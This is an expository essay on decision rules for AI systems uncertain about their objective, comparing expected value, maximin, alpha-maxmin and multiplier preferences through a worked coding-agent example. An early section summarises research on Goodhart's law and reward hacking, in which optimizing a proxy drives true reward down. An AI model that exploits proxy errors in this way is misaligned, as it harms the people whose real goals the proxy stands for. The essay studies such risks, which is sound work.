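# Decision rules between expected value and maximin for AI systems with uncertain objectives

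## What do expected value and maximin recommend when the objective is uncertain?

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. In textbook problems, the uncertainty is about facts. A farmer, for example, knows that she wants a good harvest but not whether it will rain. An AI system can also be uncertain about its objective, because its designers cannot write down everything they want and the instructions and feedback they give fit more than one interpretation. Each interpretation is a value hypothesis, a candidate for the true objective that assigns a value to every action available to the system. The probability the system assigns to a hypothesis is its credence in that hypothesis.

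Expected value and maximin are at opposite ends of a range of rules for choosing actions when the objective is uncertain. Under expected value, the system weights each action's value under each hypothesis about its objective by its credence in that hypothesis, sums the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Under maximin, it ignores the credences and takes the action whose worst value under any hypothesis is highest. *Accounting for Context* (2026) notes that philosophers who work on moral uncertainty treat expected value as the standard way to combine rival ethical theories.

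Watching people more closely does not settle which hypothesis is true. Someone who always climbs the stairs may enjoy the exercise, fear lifts, or prefer the lift but keep forgetting it exists. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) contains a short proof that for any behaviour and any reward function (a function that scores results by how good they are), some account of how people turn preferences into actions makes the behaviour consistent with the reward function. An observer can therefore use behaviour to rule out hypotheses only by assuming something about how rational people are.

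### Why optimizing a proxy goes wrong

Many systems optimize a proxy, a measured or learned stand-in for the true objective, and have no list of hypotheses about what that objective is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe the usual method in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Designers collect people's choices between pairs of alternatives, fit a neural network that predicts such choices, and infer a reward function from the network.

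Suppose three actions are each worth 5, and the proxy scores them 3, 4 and 8. The errors average zero, but a system that picks the highest score still picks an action scored 3 too high, because that error put it on top. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The more actions the system can search through, the more chances it has to find one that the proxy badly overrates.

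In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this does damage. They built small simulated environments (grids, trees and random networks of states), paired a true reward with proxies at varying distances from it, and optimized each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The environments were tiny and the rewards random, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for deployed systems, but it shows that the effect can occur without an unusual set-up.

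Their explanation is geometric. Every way of behaving in such an environment corresponds to a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in which value increases. If the proxy's direction and the true one are less than a right angle apart, optimizing the proxy almost always raises true reward at first. Once the path reaches a face, it has to run along it, and moving in a direction that still increases the proxy can then reduce true reward.

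A small average error gives no protection either. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) includes a theorem about a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. Even if the discrepancy averages zero at every level of the goal and has arbitrarily small variance, maximizing the measure can drive the expected goal to minus infinity. This happens when very large overestimates, though rare, are most common among the worst outcomes.

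Marklund and colleagues prove that, under conditions they state, a capable enough agent with a fixed objective over outcomes tends to produce catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. The capable agent is dangerous because it can find the strange outcomes that score best. They illustrate the result with a coding agent that maintains the software behind an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps its existing grid. If it acts at random, it will hardly ever get a change accepted.

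### Risk and ambiguity

An obvious remedy is for the system to consider several hypotheses about its objective instead of relying entirely on one proxy. It then needs a credence in each hypothesis, and it matters a good deal where those credences come from.

Economists separate risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where the probabilities are uncertain. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the standard illustration. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture.

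No single probability can produce that pattern, as *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) explains. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must think black has less than an even chance there too, but the two chances must add up to one. Ellsberg's interpretation is that these people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, although they do not expect the worst.

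One way to model this is to replace a single distribution with a set of priors, the probability distributions that the chooser is unwilling to rule out. The chooser then applies maximin by valuing each bet at its lowest expected value across the priors and taking the bet for which that value is highest. Suppose the priors put the share of black balls in the unknown urn anywhere between 40% and 60%. A bet on either color from that urn is then worth $40 at worst, while a bet on either color from the known urn is worth $50. The chooser therefore prefers the known urn for both colors, as Ellsberg predicted.

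If the set contains every possible distribution, the worst one for any action puts all its weight on that action's worst outcome, so maximin over priors gives the same answer as maximin over outcomes. If the set contains only one distribution, maximin over priors gives the same answer as expected value. Credences over value hypotheses look more like the unknown urn than the known one, since nobody has a record of how often such hypotheses turned out true.

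### A worked example

Suppose a company has told a coding agent to improve its software. The agent considers three actions. Bold rewrites the whole program, Middle rewrites only the parts that automated tests cover, and Safe only fixes the reported bugs. The agent also considers three hypotheses about what the company wants. Under H1, the company cares about speed and new features. Under H2, it mainly wants code that its engineers can read. Under H3, it wants, above all, that nothing its customers rely on should change. The numbers are invented and stay the same from here on.

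| Action | H1 (credence 0.6) | H2 (credence 0.3) | H3 (credence 0.1) | Expected value | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 6 | −20 | 5.8 | −20 |
| Middle | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The expected value of Bold is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6 + 1.8 − 2 = 5.8. This is 0.7 higher than Middle's, so expected value recommends Bold. Maximin recommends Safe, whose worst result is 2, compared with 0 for Middle and −20 for Bold. Neither rule picks Middle, although its expected value is a close second and its result is never negative.

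A system that used only the most likely hypothesis, H1, as its proxy objective would also choose Bold, but it would value Bold at 10 instead of 5.8, the expected value under its own credences.

These comparisons assume that values under different hypotheses share a scale, so that a 2 under H1 is worth as much as a 2 under H3. Minimax regret, another worst-case rule, compares each action with the best one available under each hypothesis and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here it would choose Middle.

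### What expected value takes on trust

Bold has a higher expected value than Middle when the credence in H3 is 10%. If H1 stays twice as likely as H2, Middle overtakes Bold once the credence in H3 passes about 13%, and Safe becomes the best option only at about 65%. A designer would have no basis in the example, and very little in practice, for choosing 10% over 14%, yet that choice determines whether expected value recommends rewriting everything or only the tested parts.

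Expected value takes unlikely disasters into account. If Bold's value under H3 had been −100, its expected value would have dropped to −2.2 and the rule would have rejected it. *Accounting for Context* mentions the complaint that theories with very little credence can have too much influence when the stakes they assign are high enough. The rule cannot account for doubt about the credences themselves.

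*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* describes the difficulty in terms of calibration. A system is calibrated if events to which it assigns a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Nobody could predictably improve a Bayesian estimate given the system's own prior, but this only reflects the prior's consistency with itself, and a consistent prior can still be badly wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) draws a related distinction between ways in which proxies fail. When the proxy is merely an imperfect correlate of the goal, Bayesian reasoning looks like the cure, though it often requires too much computation. When behaviour changes sharply as the system becomes more powerful, there may have been no warning to include in the prior.

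A good defense of expected value is that people often blame the rule for failures caused by leaving things out of the hypotheses. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* works through a case with 1,005 quantities that people might care about and a budget of 1,000 to spend on raising them, with diminishing returns. The agent knows that people care about 5 of the quantities. People also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. An agent that optimizes only the 5 known quantities spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest.

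An agent that takes the expectation over which 100 matter spreads its spending more widely, but it still neglects quantities that are expensive to raise. Suppose its hypotheses also include the possibility that value is fragile, meaning that an outcome is only as good as the worst of the things people care about. With 40 expensive quantities in the list, the agent then has to act as if all 1,005 mattered. It is still maximizing expected value, and its caution comes entirely from the hypotheses. The example assumes a complete list of candidates, which nobody has for human values.

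### What maximin reacts to

Maximin would recommend Safe even if the credence in H3 were one in a million. If the designer strikes H3 from the list, the minima for Bold, Middle and Safe become 6, 5 and 2, and maximin recommends Bold, as expected value does. Suppose the designer instead keeps H3 and adds a fourth hypothesis, with a credence of one in a thousand, under which leaving old code in place is a serious failing, so that Safe is worth −5 and the other two actions are worth 1. The minima are then −20, 0 and −5, and maximin recommends Middle. Maximin can therefore recommend any of the three actions, depending on whether the list includes a hypothesis that the system considers nearly certain to be false.

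*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* applies this objection to a larger case. Suppose a trillion trillion quantities might each be essential, but only one is. A rule that takes the minimum over the possibilities treats every quantity as essential. If one of them has already fallen below zero, the rule will give up almost any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of bringing it back. The essay mainly argues that anyone with a good reason to expect the minimum to do better can include that reason in their credences and values and trade it off against everything else. Its author admits that the argument is not fully proven.

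A reader's reply to the essay describes a case where maximin seems right. A driver has to cross ground that an enemy has mined in the places he expects the driver to go, so it would be a mistake to average over the possible layouts as if they were equally likely. No adversary chooses the hypotheses about an AI system's values in this way. But a system that searches hard for the options its proxy scores highest is, in effect, searching for the places where the proxy is wrong, so its situation is closer to the driver's than one might expect.

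Neither rule helps when the true objective is missing from the list of hypotheses. If no hypothesis accounts for customers who rely on the old program, both rules recommend that the coding agent rewrite it.

### Two things to set

A designer can choose a rule between expected value and maximin by separately adjusting which hypotheses or priors count and how much weight the worst of them gets.

In the example, changing the set of priors can be enough to make maximin select Middle. If the credence in H3 can lie anywhere between 5% and 20%, with H1 still twice as likely as H2, the lowest expected values over that set are about 2.9 for Bold, 4.5 for Middle and 2 for Safe. Putting some weight on the worst case also selects Middle. With the original credences, scoring each action by 90% of its expected value plus 10% of its minimum gives Bold 3.22, Middle 4.59 and Safe 2. Ellsberg proposed a mixture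 of this form, in which the weight on the best estimate represented the chooser's confidence in it.

Recent work on AI mostly adjusts the set of objectives that maximin considers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against the least favourable of all reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy. The protection holds only if the true reward has that correlation. Including every conceivable reward function does not work, because no course of action is safe against all of them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* cites a 2017 result that, whatever a system does, some reward function makes its conduct half as bad as the worst conduct available to it.

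The two adjustments are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. In the earlier example of the urn with an unknown mixture, a bettor who thinks the share of black balls is between 25% and 75% and counts only the worst case values a bet on either colour at $25. A bettor who considers every mixture possible, from no black balls to all black, and puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case and one quarter on the best also values either bet at $25. Machina and Siniscalchi report a similar result for another of Ellsberg's urns and conclude that the set of priors and the weight are not separately identified. We can therefore infer little about how cautious a system is from a weight of three quarters unless we know which priors it applies to.

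## What does alpha-maxmin do, and what does its weight measure?

The bettor who puts three quarters of the weight on the worst mixture of balls and one quarter on the best is using a rule called alpha-maxmin. Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize, published the first version in a three-page discussion paper in February 1951. He had in mind situations where the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, the chooser finds each action's best and worst value, fixes a weight for each, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. Hurwicz fixed the weight on the best case. Economists now usually fix the weight on the worst case and call it α:

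score = α × worst value + (1 − α) × best value

In the coding agent example, Bold's best value is 10 and its worst is −20, so it scores 10 − 30α. Middle scores 6 − 6α and Safe always scores 2. Bold scores highest when α is below 1/6, Middle when α is between 1/6 and 2/3, and Safe when α is above 2/3.

The rule is maximin when α is 1 and maximax, which takes the action with the highest best value, when α is 0. No value of α gives expected value, because the score doesn't use the credences. If the credence in H3 rose from 0.1 to 0.9, neither switching point would change. The score also ignores values between the best and the worst. If Bold were worth −20 under H2 instead of 6, its expected value would fall from 5.8 to −2, but its Hurwicz score would stay the same.

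### Why only the extremes count

In a second paper of 1951, Hurwicz derived from a few conditions on preferences that only an option's best and worst values matter. Kenneth Arrow later helped him tidy the proof. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version with four conditions. First, preferences are transitive, and every option is at least as good as itself. Second, an option that does at least as well as another under every hypothesis is at least as good overall, and one that does better under every hypothesis is better overall. Third, shuffling an option's values among the hypotheses makes no difference. Fourth, merging two hypotheses makes no difference to a comparison if each of the options being compared has the same value under both.

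To prove this, we write each option as a list of its values under three hypotheses and compare (0, 0, 10) with (10, 10, 0). Each option has the same value under the first two hypotheses, so we can merge those and compare (0, 10) with (10, 0). These differ only by a shuffle, so the chooser is indifferent between them, and therefore between (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0). Shuffling (10, 10, 0) into (0, 10, 10) shows that (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good. Any option (0, x, 10) with x between 0 and 10 lies between those two, so it must be equally good.

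The merging condition suits value hypotheses well, because nobody can say whether "the company wants readable code" is one hypothesis or three, and a rule whose advice depended on the count would be arbitrary. The shuffling condition is harder to accept. It implies that Bold's −20 should count the same under a hypothesis with credence 0.1 as under one with credence 0.6, which is reasonable only for a system with no credences worth using.

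Most people would also say that the option (0, 10, 10) is better than (0, 0, 10), because it is better under one hypothesis and equal under the others. Adding that requirement makes the four conditions inconsistent. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson reached the same result independently and presents it as an impossibility theorem. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight the middle cases.

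### From outcomes to priors

People usually know more than Hurwicz assumed, and a set of priors can represent what they know. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that a chooser's preferences satisfy a short list of conditions exactly when the chooser applies maximin over some set of priors, a rule known as maxmin expected utility.

*α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Hartmann, 2021) lists the conditions. The one that separates the rule from expected value is uncertainty aversion: if you like one bet at least as much as another, you must like any blend of the two at least as much as the second. Suppose you are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in the urn with unknown proportions. Putting half your stake on each colour earns $50 whichever ball comes out. Under this condition, you may prefer that sure $50 to either bet alone,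 but you may not prefer either bet to the sure $50.

Hill (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, recalls an example of Ellsberg's with two urns that hold balls of ten colours, in equal numbers in one urn and in unknown proportions in the other. Many people would rather bet on a colour from the unknown urn. Suppose the prize is $100 and the chooser considers every mixture possible. Maxmin expected utility then values the bet at $10 on the known urn and $0 on the unknown one. A weight of 0.7 on the worst mixture and 0.3 on the best values the bet on the unknown urn at $30, so the chooser prefers it. With two colours, that bet is still worth $30 but the bet on the known urn is worth $50, so the same weights also produce the usual preference for the known urn.

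Alpha-maxmin makes this the general rule:

score = α × lowest expected value over the set of priors + (1 − α) × highest expected value over the set

Alpha-maxmin is Hurwicz's criterion when its set of priors contains every distribution, and it is expected value for any α when the set contains a single prior. A designer generally has to shrink the set to get back to expected value. Setting α to one half gives expected value only when the set is symmetric around some central prior.

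In the usual interpretation, the set of priors represents how much ambiguity the chooser perceives, and the weight represents the chooser's attitude to it. This interpretation comes from Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci's *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002; journal version 2004).

Their method starts from choices alone. One action is unambiguously better than another if it stays better when both are blended with any third action in any proportion, so that no opportunity to hedge could reverse the ranking. They prove that these are the rankings on which every prior in a particular set agrees, and they use that set to measure perceived ambiguity. They account for the remaining choices by valuing each action at a weighted average of its worst and best expected values over the set. The weight can differ from one action to another. It is a single α only if the chooser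 is indifferent between any two actions with the same range of expected values. If two people have the same set, the one who puts more weight on the worst value is more averse to ambiguity, so maxmin expected utility, which puts all the weight there, is the most averse attitude possible for a given set.

In the earlier set of priors for the coding agent, H3 has a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and the rest is split 2:1 between H1 and H2. Over this set, Bold's expected value ranges from 2.93 to 7.23 and Middle's from 4.53 to 5.38. Bold's score is therefore about 7.23 − 4.3α and Middle's is 5.38 − 0.85α. The agent chooses Bold when α is below about 0.54 and Middle when it is above, and it never chooses Safe. With an α of 0.4, the agent would choose Bold here, but it would choose Middle if every prior were allowed.

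In this example, changing α has the same effect as changing the credence in H3 between 5% and 20%. The recommendation switches at a credence of about 13%, as it does under expected value. The two are equivalent because Bold and Middle both do worst at the same end of the set. If an action did well under H3, it would do worst at the other end, and no single credence would reproduce all the scores.

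### The rule that does reach expected value

The rule that joins expected value to maximin is a different mixture:

score = (1 − ε) × expected value + ε × minimum

It goes back to the statisticians J. L. Hodges and E. L. Lehmann, who in 1952 considered someone who only partly trusts their prior. They suggested that this person choose the procedure with the best average result under the prior, out of those whose worst result stays within a set limit. In the example, any limit between −20 and 0 excludes only Bold and leaves Middle as the best choice.

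Ellsberg turned the idea into a weighted sum in 1961 and applied it to an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose winning is worth 6, the best guess is 30 balls of each colour, and the score gives a weight of one quarter to the estimate and three quarters to the worst case. Then a bet on red scores 2 and a bet on yellow scores 0.5. If both bets also win on black, their scores become 2.5 and 4, so the preference reverses. Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose this way. Expected value cannot produce this reversal, because black adds the same amount to both bets.

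Ellsberg also imagined a critic who complains that the rule counts bad outcomes twice, because the estimate already includes them at their proper weight. His cautious chooser replies that the estimate rests on very little. The rule tends to select actions whose expected value changes little across the reasonable distributions, without giving up much expected value under the best guess. The reply is persuasive in the coding agent's case, because choosing Middle over Bold lowers expected value by 0.7 and raises the worst result by 20.

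With the mixture, Bold scores 5.8 − 25.8ε, Middle scores 5.1 − 5.1ε and Safe scores 2. Bold scores highest when ε is below about 0.034, Middle when ε is between about 0.034 and 0.61, and Safe when ε is above that. So only a designer who is almost certain of the credences would let the agent rewrite the whole program.

| Rule | Bold wins | Middle wins | Safe wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-maxmin, every prior allowed | α below 0.17 | α from 0.17 to 0.67 | α above 0.67 |
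| Alpha-maxmin, H3 between 0.05 and 0.2 | α below 0.54 | α above 0.54 | never |
| Mixture of expected value and minimum | ε below 0.034 | ε from 0.034 to 0.61 | ε above 0.61 |

Alpha-maxmin mixes the worst case with the best case, while ε-contamination mixes it with expected value, so adding an unlikely hypothesis can affect their scores very differently. Suppose a designer adds one with a credence of one in a thousand, under which Bold is worth 100 and the other actions are worth what they are under H2. With every prior allowed and α at 0.8, Bold's score rises from −14 to 4, which beats 1.2 for Middle and 2 for Safe. With ε at 0.8, Bold's score stays near −14.8. Alpha-maxmin can favor an action because it is very valuable under a hypothesis that is almost certainly false, just as maximin can reject one because it is very bad under such a hypothesis. This is a serious weakness in a system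 that searches many actions for the highest score, because some action will usually be very valuable under some hypothesis.

### One pattern of choices, many weights

The average of the worst and best expected values, with weight α on the worst, equals the midpoint between them minus (2α − 1) times half the gap. If α falls towards one half and the set grows to match, the two changes can cancel, leaving the average the same. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, work out exactly when this happens, extending an earlier result by Marciano Siniscalchi.

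Suppose two versions of the rule have weights α₁ and α₂, with α₂ the larger and both above one half. For any two priors p and q in the second version's set, let r be the point on the line through them that lies beyond p and is γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)/(2α₁ − 1) times as far from q as p is. If the first version's set consists of all such points r, the two versions rank every possible action identically. Choices can show whether α is above or below one half, but a range of weights on that side may fit them, each with its own set of priors.

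The running example has such a pair. Maximin over priors that give H3 between 0.05 and 0.2 makes the same choices as alpha-maxmin with a weight of 0.8 over priors that give it between 0 and 0.25. Over the wider set, Bold's expected value runs from 1.5 to 8.67, and 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 8.67 is 2.93, which is also its lowest value over the narrower set. Middle scores 4.53 under both rules. Designers could therefore describe the same agent as entirely pessimistic about a modest amount of ambiguity or as fairly pessimistic about a larger amount.

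In this case the weight can't go below 0.8, because the set would then have to include a negative probability for H3. Hartmann proves that the weights that fit a given pattern of choices always form a closed interval, and that the largest set gives some event a probability of zero. In one of his examples the weights run from 5/8 to 1. If the set contains every distribution over three or more hypotheses, only one α fits, but an observer would have to see choices among many actions to find it. Someone who saw the agent take Middle instead of Bold or Safe, and nothing else, would know only that α was between 1/6 and 2/3.

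The mixture with expected value has a similar problem, as Frick and colleagues point out. Its weight, ε, has a definite meaning only if everyone agrees which minimum it applies to. The worked example used an ε of 0.1 and took the minimum over every hypothesis. An ε of 0.2 gives the same scores if the minimum is taken over a smaller set of priors, those that are half the agent's credences and half any distribution.

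Equivalent descriptions can also lead to different scores when new information arrives. Suppose the company tells the agent that it doesn't care whether engineers can read the code. This rules out H2, and the agent revises every prior in its set by Bayes' rule. The agent with α at 1 now gives H3 a probability between 7% and 27% and scores Bold at 1.82. The agent with α at 0.8 gives H3 a probability between 0% and 33% and scores Bold at 2.00.

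Frick and colleagues give an example with a wider gap. Two choosers both value a bet at a third of its prize. After they learn that one of three possible states is ruled out, one values the bet at 0.44 of the prize and the other at 0.50. An observer could not have told them apart from their earlier choices.

### Attempts to pin the weight down

Ghirardato and colleagues' method derives one set and one weight from choices, but it does not fully solve the problem. Koshevoy, Grant and colleagues (2011) showed in *The α-MEU model* that with finitely many states, the conditions for a constant weight hold only if α is 0 or 1. They also give an example with infinitely many states in which the conditions can hold. An AI system with a list of value hypotheses is in the finite case.

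Suppose an agent has three hypotheses, allows every prior over them and uses an α of 0.7. From its choices, the method recovers a smaller set of priors, none of which puts more than 0.7 on a single hypothesis. Relative to this smaller set, the weight on the worst case is about 0.57 for an action worth 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other two, and 1 for an action worth 1 under two hypotheses and 0 under the third. The agent applies a constant weight, but an economist using the method would conclude that its attitude to ambiguity varies between actions.

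Hartmann fixes α in advance and asks which preferences fit it. He compares each action with its mirror image, an action that gains whatever the first one loses. The mirror image of Bold is worth −10, −6 and 20. With α at 0.8 and the credence in H3 between 0 and 0.25, Bold scores 2.93 and its mirror image scores −7.23. Weighting these scores 0.8 and 0.2, adding them and dividing by 2α − 1 (0.6) gives 1.5, Bold's lowest expected value over that set of credences. Anyone who knows α can therefore recover the worst case from the scores, and Hartmann can state his conditions for any α by adapting Gilboa and Schmeidler's. The method fails when α is one half, because it would require dividing by zero. It also leaves open which α to start from. A version of the theorem that does not fix α is possible, but Hartmann finds it less compelling because the set of credences is no longer unique and the conditions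 are hard to test.

Frick and colleagues add a second ranking to the one people give when forced to choose. It includes only the comparisons that people consider uncontroversial, so it can leave many pairs of actions unranked. One action is uncontroversially better than another if it has a higher expected value under every prior in the set. They require the forced choice to favour an action whenever both its worst and its best expected value are at least as high as the alternative's. Together, the two rankings determine the set and, unless the set contains only one prior, α.

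The two descriptions of the coding agent now lead to different predictions. If the credence in H3 is at most 0.2, Bold beats Safe under every prior. If it can be as high as 0.25, Bold's expected value falls to 1.5 under the worst prior, and the comparison with Safe is open to dispute. An experimenter could find out which comparisons someone considers beyond dispute by charging a small fee for the right to change a choice later, since people should not pay it for choices they are sure of.

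Hill uses different bets instead of a second ranking. He adds bets whose odds are given only as a range, such as a 25% to 75% chance of winning. Such a bet can distinguish the two bettors who both valued the unknown urn at $25. The first has an α of 0.75 and allows every mixture, while the second has an α of 1 and allows only mixtures between 25% and 75%. If the chance of winning $100 could be anything from 0% to 100%, the first bettor values the bet at $25 and the second at $0.

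The method assumes that people have the same attitude to imprecision they read about as to imprecision in their own beliefs. If these attitudes differ, the weight recovered from the stated ranges is not the weight they apply to their own beliefs. Hill extends the construction to α-UA preferences, a broad family that adds a weight on the best case to other cautious rules, including some that penalize unlikely priors instead of excluding them.

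### Does a designer who writes down the set escape the problem?

Economists have to infer the set and the weight from what people choose, but a designer can write both into the system. A designer who decides that the credence in H3 should range from 0.05 to 0.2 knows that raising α past 0.54 will change the agent's choice from Bold to Middle, even if the agent's choices could also be described in another way.

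The problem returns when the designer borrows α from elsewhere. Suppose experimenters estimate a weight of 0.6 from a group's choices and a designer copies it into the coding agent. The agent will be as cautious as those people only if its set of priors is as wide as theirs, and their choices alone may not reveal how wide that is. At 0.6, Middle has a small lead over Bold with the narrow set, but if every prior is allowed, Bold scores −8, far behind both alternatives.

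Frick and colleagues' second ranking suggests that the designer can choose the set by asking the company which comparisons the agent should treat as settled, instead of asking for a range of probabilities. If the company denies that rewriting everything is clearly better than fixing bugs, the set has to include priors that give H3 more than about 23%, since Bold beats Safe under every prior that gives H3 less than that. A company can answer questions about actions more easily than vague questions about probabilities, although it may well give inconsistent answers about a long list of actions.

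An outside auditor who sees only an agent's actions is in a worse position than the designer. Nehring (2016) argues that formal inference alone cannot establish anything beyond behaviour from purely behavioural data. If the rule was written by hand, the designer's documents would show which set it uses. If the agent's caution came from training, there may be no written set to consult, and the auditor would have to test the agent with bets like Hill's or watch how its choices change as it learns more.

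Even a well-chosen set of priors needs a boundary. Raising the upper limit on H3 from 0.2 to 0.25 lowers the α at which the rule switches from Bold to Middle from 0.54 to about 0.40. The set then includes a prior that puts 0.25 on H3 but excludes one that puts 0.26 on it, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would justify treating the two so differently.

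## How do multiplier, variational and smooth ambiguity preferences limit the worst case?

A designer can assign a penalty to each prior instead of choosing which priors to include in a set. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) described a family of rules that do this, called variational preferences, in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*.

Imagine a game. The chooser picks an action, and then an adversary picks the prior that makes the action look worst. The adversary may pick any prior at all, but has to compensate the chooser for it, and some priors cost more than others:

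score = the lowest value, over all priors p, of (expected value under p + cost of p)

The cost function has to meet only the weak conditions listed in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2008). It must be zero for at least one prior, convex, and lower semicontinuous, which rules out certain jumps in its value.

Expected value and maximin over a set of priors are both special cases of variational preferences. If the adversary's penalty is zero for the agent's own credences and infinite for every other prior, the adversary must choose those credences and the score is expected value. If the penalty is zero for every prior in some set and infinite outside it, the score is the lowest expected value over the set. Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, explain that an agent using maximin treats every prior in the set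 as equally plausible, while a general penalty function lets the agent treat some priors as more plausible than others.

### Relative entropy as the price

The best-known cost function is a number θ multiplied by the relative entropy of the adversary's prior p with respect to the agent's credences q. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another. With three hypotheses it is

R(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/q₃)

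The relative entropy of p with respect to q is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if p gives any probability to a hypothesis that q rules out, so the adversary can't use a hypothesis that is missing from the agent's list. Economists call the resulting rule multiplier preferences. When θ is small, the adversary faces only a small penalty for moving p away from q.

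In the coding agent example, the credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose θ is 20 and the adversary raises the probability of H3, keeping H1 twice as likely as H2. The penalty is 1.85 for raising it to 0.25 and 2.07 for raising it to 0.26. With a set of priors that ends at 0.25, the adversary could choose 0.25 without a penalty but could not choose 0.26. The penalty for putting all the probability on H3 is θ times ln 10, or about 46.

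The idea came from robust control, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, when the model of it may be wrong. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* presents the standard version, in which an adversary disturbs the system in every period and incurs a penalty of θ times the square of the disturbance. As θ grows, the solution approaches the ordinary solution without an adversary. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the method into macroeconomics, where the adversary distorts a household's or a government's model of the economy.

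The size of θ means little without its units. QuantEcon reproduces a model of household saving, with parameters estimated from post-war American data, in which θ is 5 million. This changes household saving as much as raising the discount factor (the weight on the next period relative to this one) from 0.9971 to 0.9995 would, even though such a large θ might seem to imply almost complete trust in the model.

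### Solving the adversary's problem

The adversary's problem has an exact solution. The derivation below follows the book chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, with θ for the penalty.

Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the action's values under the three hypotheses. The adversary minimizes the expected value under p plus θR(p‖q), and the probabilities have to add up to one. Raising the probability of hypothesis i changes the total at the rate vᵢ + θ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + θ. At the minimum this rate must be the same for every hypothesis, or the adversary could gain by moving a little probability from one to another. So ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals −vᵢ/θ plus a constant, which gives

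pᵢ = qᵢ exp(−vᵢ/θ) / Z, where Z = E[exp(−value/θ)]

Here E is the average under the agent's own credences, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The worse the action does under a hypothesis, the more the adversary raises that hypothesis's probability. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

To find the score, we take logarithms, which gives ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = −vᵢ/θ − ln Z. Averaging this under p and multiplying by θ gives the adversary's cost, which is minus the expected value under p, minus θ ln Z. When we add the expected value under p, it cancels, and what remains is

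score = −θ ln E[exp(−value/θ)]

For Bold with θ at 20, the three exponentials are 0.61, 0.74 and 2.72. Their average under the credences is 0.858, and −20 ln 0.858 is 3.06. The adversary's distribution is 0.42, 0.26 and 0.32. Bold's expected value under that distribution is −0.54, and adding the adversary's penalty of 3.60 also gives 3.06. Middle scores 5.02. The adversary raises the probability of H3 only to 0.13 for Middle, because Middle loses much less than Bold if H3 is true.

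| θ | Bold | Middle | Safe | Adversary's probability of H3 against Bold | Against Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 5.80 | 5.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 3.06 | 5.02 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 5 | −8.64 | 4.69 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 1 | −17.70 | 2.27 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| approaching 0 | −20 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Bold has the highest score when θ is above about 60, Middle when θ is between about 0.87 and 60, and Safe below that.

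When θ is very large, the exponential is nearly a straight line and the score approaches expected value. Keeping one more term of the expansion gives a useful approximation:

score ≈ mean − variance / (2θ)

Bold's variance is 77.16 and Middle's is 3.09. At θ = 100, the approximation gives Bold 5.41, close to the exact 5.39. At θ = 20 it gives 3.87, which is too high by 0.8 because the approximation doesn't account for how lopsided Bold's results are. At θ = 1 it gives −32.8, which is lower than Bold's worst possible value.

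When θ is very small, the term for the worst hypothesis becomes much larger than the others, and the score approaches the worst value plus θ ln(1/credence in the worst hypothesis). As θ goes to zero, the rule becomes maximin over every hypothesis with a credence above zero. The same approximation explains the lower switching point, because Middle scores about 2.30θ for small θ, which drops below Safe's 2 once θ is below about 0.87.

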